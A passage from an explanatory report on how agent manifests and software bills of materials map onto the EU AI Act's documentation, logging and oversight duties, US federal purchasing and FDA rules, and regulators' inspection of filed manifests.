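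These duties now start later than planned. According to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, compliance had become harder than expected partly because technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates its entry into force to 27 July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amendments also simplify documentation for small, medium-sized and somewhat larger companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

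The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component. AI that only provides automation, convenience or more efficient service doesn't count, even inside a regulated product. An agent in a factory machine that orders spare parts would probably not be subject to the high-risk duties, unless its maker also intended it to protect people or property.

For systems that remain high-risk, Annex IV of the Act sets out the technical documentation, Article 12 covers logging, and Article 14 covers human oversight. The table below matches the main items in these provisions to fields in existing formats, using the recruitment agent as the example.

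| What the Act requires | Closest manifest field | What the field leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose, provider and version | Agent identity in AgentRiskBOM, or the main component in CycloneDX | Little, though the purpose is free text |
| How the system interacts with other software and AI systems | Services in CycloneDX, tools and other agents in AgentRiskBOM | What happens in each interaction |
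| Versions of relevant software | Components | Nothing important |
| Use of other companies' trained models and tools | Model component, with its supplier | How the provider adapted and combined them |
| How components build on one another | Dependencies | The reasons for the design |
| Training data, its origin and its preparation | Dataset entries in an ML-BOM or SPDX | Why the provider chose this data |
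| Test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed | Evidence and signatories in CycloneDX declarations | The full reports, unless the file links to them |
| Cybersecurity measures | Sandbox and network fields in AgentRiskBOM | Whether the measures work |
| Planned changes to the system | None | Everything |
| Risk management system | None | Everything |
| Monitoring plan for after the sale | None | Everything |
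| Automatic logging of events | Audit fields in AgentRiskBOM | The logs themselves |
| Effective human oversight | Approval fields in AgentRiskBOM | Whether the person can and does intervene |

The inventory items match best. Whoever prepares the recruitment agent's documentation could generate the software versions, the model details and some of the dataset information from a bill of materials, and regenerate them after each update. This would save work because the Act requires providers to keep the documentation up to date. The items that match poorly mostly explain why the provider made a choice or how it manages a process. A company could put a 30-page risk management plan into a CycloneDX property, but doing so would have no benefit.

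Declaring in a manifest that a system keeps logs does not show that it meets the legal duties on logging. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor how it works. Other articles require providers and the organisations that use the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a manifest stated "tool calls logged, kept for 180 days", an inspector could see that the retention period was at best borderline, since most six-month periods are longer than 180 days. But the inspector would have to open the log to find out whether it recorded the rejection of a particular applicant.

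Article 14 is even harder to capture in a field. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), interpret the system's output, override it and stop it. An approval field records that a person has to click before the agent rejects an applicant, but not whether that person understands the ranking or has time to question it. If the person approves 300 rejections an hour, the field would still be accurate, but the oversight would probably fall short of what the Act requires.

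The purchasing assistant is more likely to benefit from the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which have applied to new models since August 2025. A model's provider must prepare technical documentation under Annex XI for the authorities, and separate information under Annex XII for companies that build the model into their own systems. The Annex XII information includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, licence, input formats and maximum input size. Much of this would fit the fields of an ML-BOM, but the Act doesn't prescribe a machine-readable format here either. Providers of many open-source models are exempt from both documentation requirements. Like a model card, the documentation can't include the assistant's approval rule.

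### US federal purchasing

US federal agencies previously had to obtain a signed statement, the Common Form, from software producers before using certain software. The form attested that the producers followed secure development practices. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) withdrew this uniform requirement on 23 January. Russell Vought heads the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies buy and manage technology.

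Agencies may still use the common form for secure software attestation, but it is no longer mandatory. Each agency must now develop security requirements that match its own risks, and must still keep a complete inventory of its software and hardware. Agencies may also require producers by contract to supply a current SBOM on request. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes this as a move away from a "one-size fits-all" approach. Suppliers could now face a different set of questions from every agency.

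According to a footnote in the memorandum, an agency that wants SBOMs from a cloud platform should specify in its contract an SBOM of the "runtime production environment". This is the software running for customers, which can differ from an earlier build. The same wording would suit the purchasing assistant, but an agency would have to ask separately what the assistant's logins allow it to do.

Agencies also keep inventories of AI. In April 2025 the same office told them to list their AI use cases at least once a year and publish most of the results. These inventories describe uses, such as "sorts incoming invoices", rather than components. An official could use one to find the AI agents an agency uses for purchasing, but would need a manifest for each agent to find which ones connect to a particular email server. Linking the two would take little work, since each inventory entry would need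 only the address of a manifest.

Friedman and Leiserson suggest that buyers start with obligations that don't depend on a particular format, and point to two existing models. The payment card industry's security standard requires companies to keep an inventory of their custom software and the third-party components in it, without prescribing the details. A US law passed for the 2023 budget year makes federal contractors certify that they don't use hardware components from three named Chinese companies. A buyer could similarly ask a supplier to certify that no agent in its product can make payments without approval.

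Buyers can easily put questions to suppliers without a new standard, but they learn only about what they thought to ask. Friedman and Leiserson note that contract law and the law on false claims against the government offer some protection against untrue answers if the requirements are clear. Suppliers should also have to list their known unknowns, because otherwise they could answer "no known problem" without having checked anything.

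### Medical devices as a precedent

An SBOM can be a condition for selling a product, as it is for some medical devices in the United States. Since March 2023, US law has required manufacturers to include one when they ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattacks. The SBOM must cover commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. From October 2023 the FDA could refuse to accept an application without one.

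Reviewers can use the SBOM to identify which components to examine, but the law doesn't treat it as proof that a device is secure. A manufacturer must also submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale, and must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, including updates. In its guidance, the FDA also asks for security testing and an assessment of known vulnerabilities in the listed components.

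Beyond the general minimum for an SBOM, the FDA also asks manufacturers to state whether each component is still supported and when that support will end, because a hospital may use an infusion pump for ten years or more. A financial regulator could similarly add facts that matter in its field to an ordinary SBOM for payment agents, such as the highest payment allowed without approval, the accounts the agent can pay, and the party that enforces the limit.

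The comparison with medical devices has limits. A device reaches the FDA as a defined product, and its manufacturer controls most of what changes afterwards. The purchasing assistant gets its authority after the sale, when the company using it connects it to a bank. A regulator that examined only the supplier's version would review an agent that had no bank credentials yet. The regulator would also need a second file from the company that uses the agent, or a rule that limits what customers may connect to it.

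### Government standards for agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its aims include industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST also proposed a project on how organisations could identify agents and control what they are authorised to do. The project could help with the credential entries in a manifest, because an agent with its own identity doesn't need to share a login with other programs.

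Identity alone won't produce a complete inventory. Friedman and Leiserson describe agents that a system creates for one task, which act with someone else's authority and disappear when they finish. If the purchasing assistant started a new helper to check each invoice, a manifest written beforehand couldn't list the individual helpers. It could list the template the assistant uses to create them and the most authority any of them can receive.

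Singapore published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, to define the points at which a person must approve an action, and to use technical controls throughout the agent's life. The 500-euro rule is an example of an approval point. The framework is closer to an auditor's questions than the G7's list is, because it starts with what the agent can do instead of what it contains. But it is advice on how to manage an agent, and two companies could follow it and still record their approval rules in ways that no program could compare.

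### What a regulator could do with the files

If a financial regulator required manifests for payment agents and received 2,000 of them in one format, it could search them for every agent that can pay more than 10,000 euros without approval. It could compare an agent's manifest with last year's and ask why the supplier had removed a control. It could also see that 600 of the agents relied on the same model supplier, a concentration of risk that no single company could see from its own records.

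The regulator could also search the manifests for a recalled component, such as a compromised email server, to find which companies to warn. The search would miss any agent whose manifest left the component out. If 300 agents used the server and one in ten of their manifests omitted it, the search would miss 30 agents. The regulator should therefore issue a public warning as well.

All of these tasks depend on shared fields and units, which free-form properties don't provide.

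| Task | Can the regulator do it from the files? | What it needs besides the files |
|---|---|---|
| Find agents that declare a certain tool | Yes | A public warning, for agents whose files omit it |
| Spot a control that a supplier has removed | Yes, if the supplier updated the file | Notice of changes between filings |
| Confirm that a login is read-only | No | The database's own list of rights, or a test |
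| Confirm that large payments wait for approval | No | A test of the payment service, and the bank's records |
| Judge whether approvers pay attention | No | False invoices, or a study of past decisions |
| Establish who caused a wrong payment | No | Logs, and the manifest that applied on the day |

### When filing replaces checking

A regulator that collects 2,000 signed files may come to treat collecting them as the goal. Vought made this complaint about the old US attestation rules in a memorandum, writing that they "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". The memorandum gives no figures, so it is evidence of why the government changed course but not of how the rules performed. The problem is still plausible, because an official can count missing files in a minute, while testing one payment service takes days and needs an expert.

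Filing manifests can also reward the wrong suppliers. Suppose one company declares that its assistant's login can write to the accounts database, while a competitor with the same login copies "read-only" from the tool's description. The regulator will question only the first company. If nobody tests the logins, companies will learn to declare less.

Inspecting a random sample would reduce this problem at moderate cost. Suppose 5% of the 2,000 manifests hide a payment tool. If inspectors choose 60 agents at random and always find a hidden tool when there is one, their chance of finding at least one is:

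1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

With 60 inspections instead of 2,000, the inspectors would learn that the problem exists and could roughly estimate its size, but they wouldn't know which of the other 1,940 files were false. The calculation also assumes that a company can't prepare for the visit. An agent's operator can remove a tool before the visit and restore it afterwards, so inspectors would need to arrive unannounced or compare the manifest with logs that the operator can't edit.
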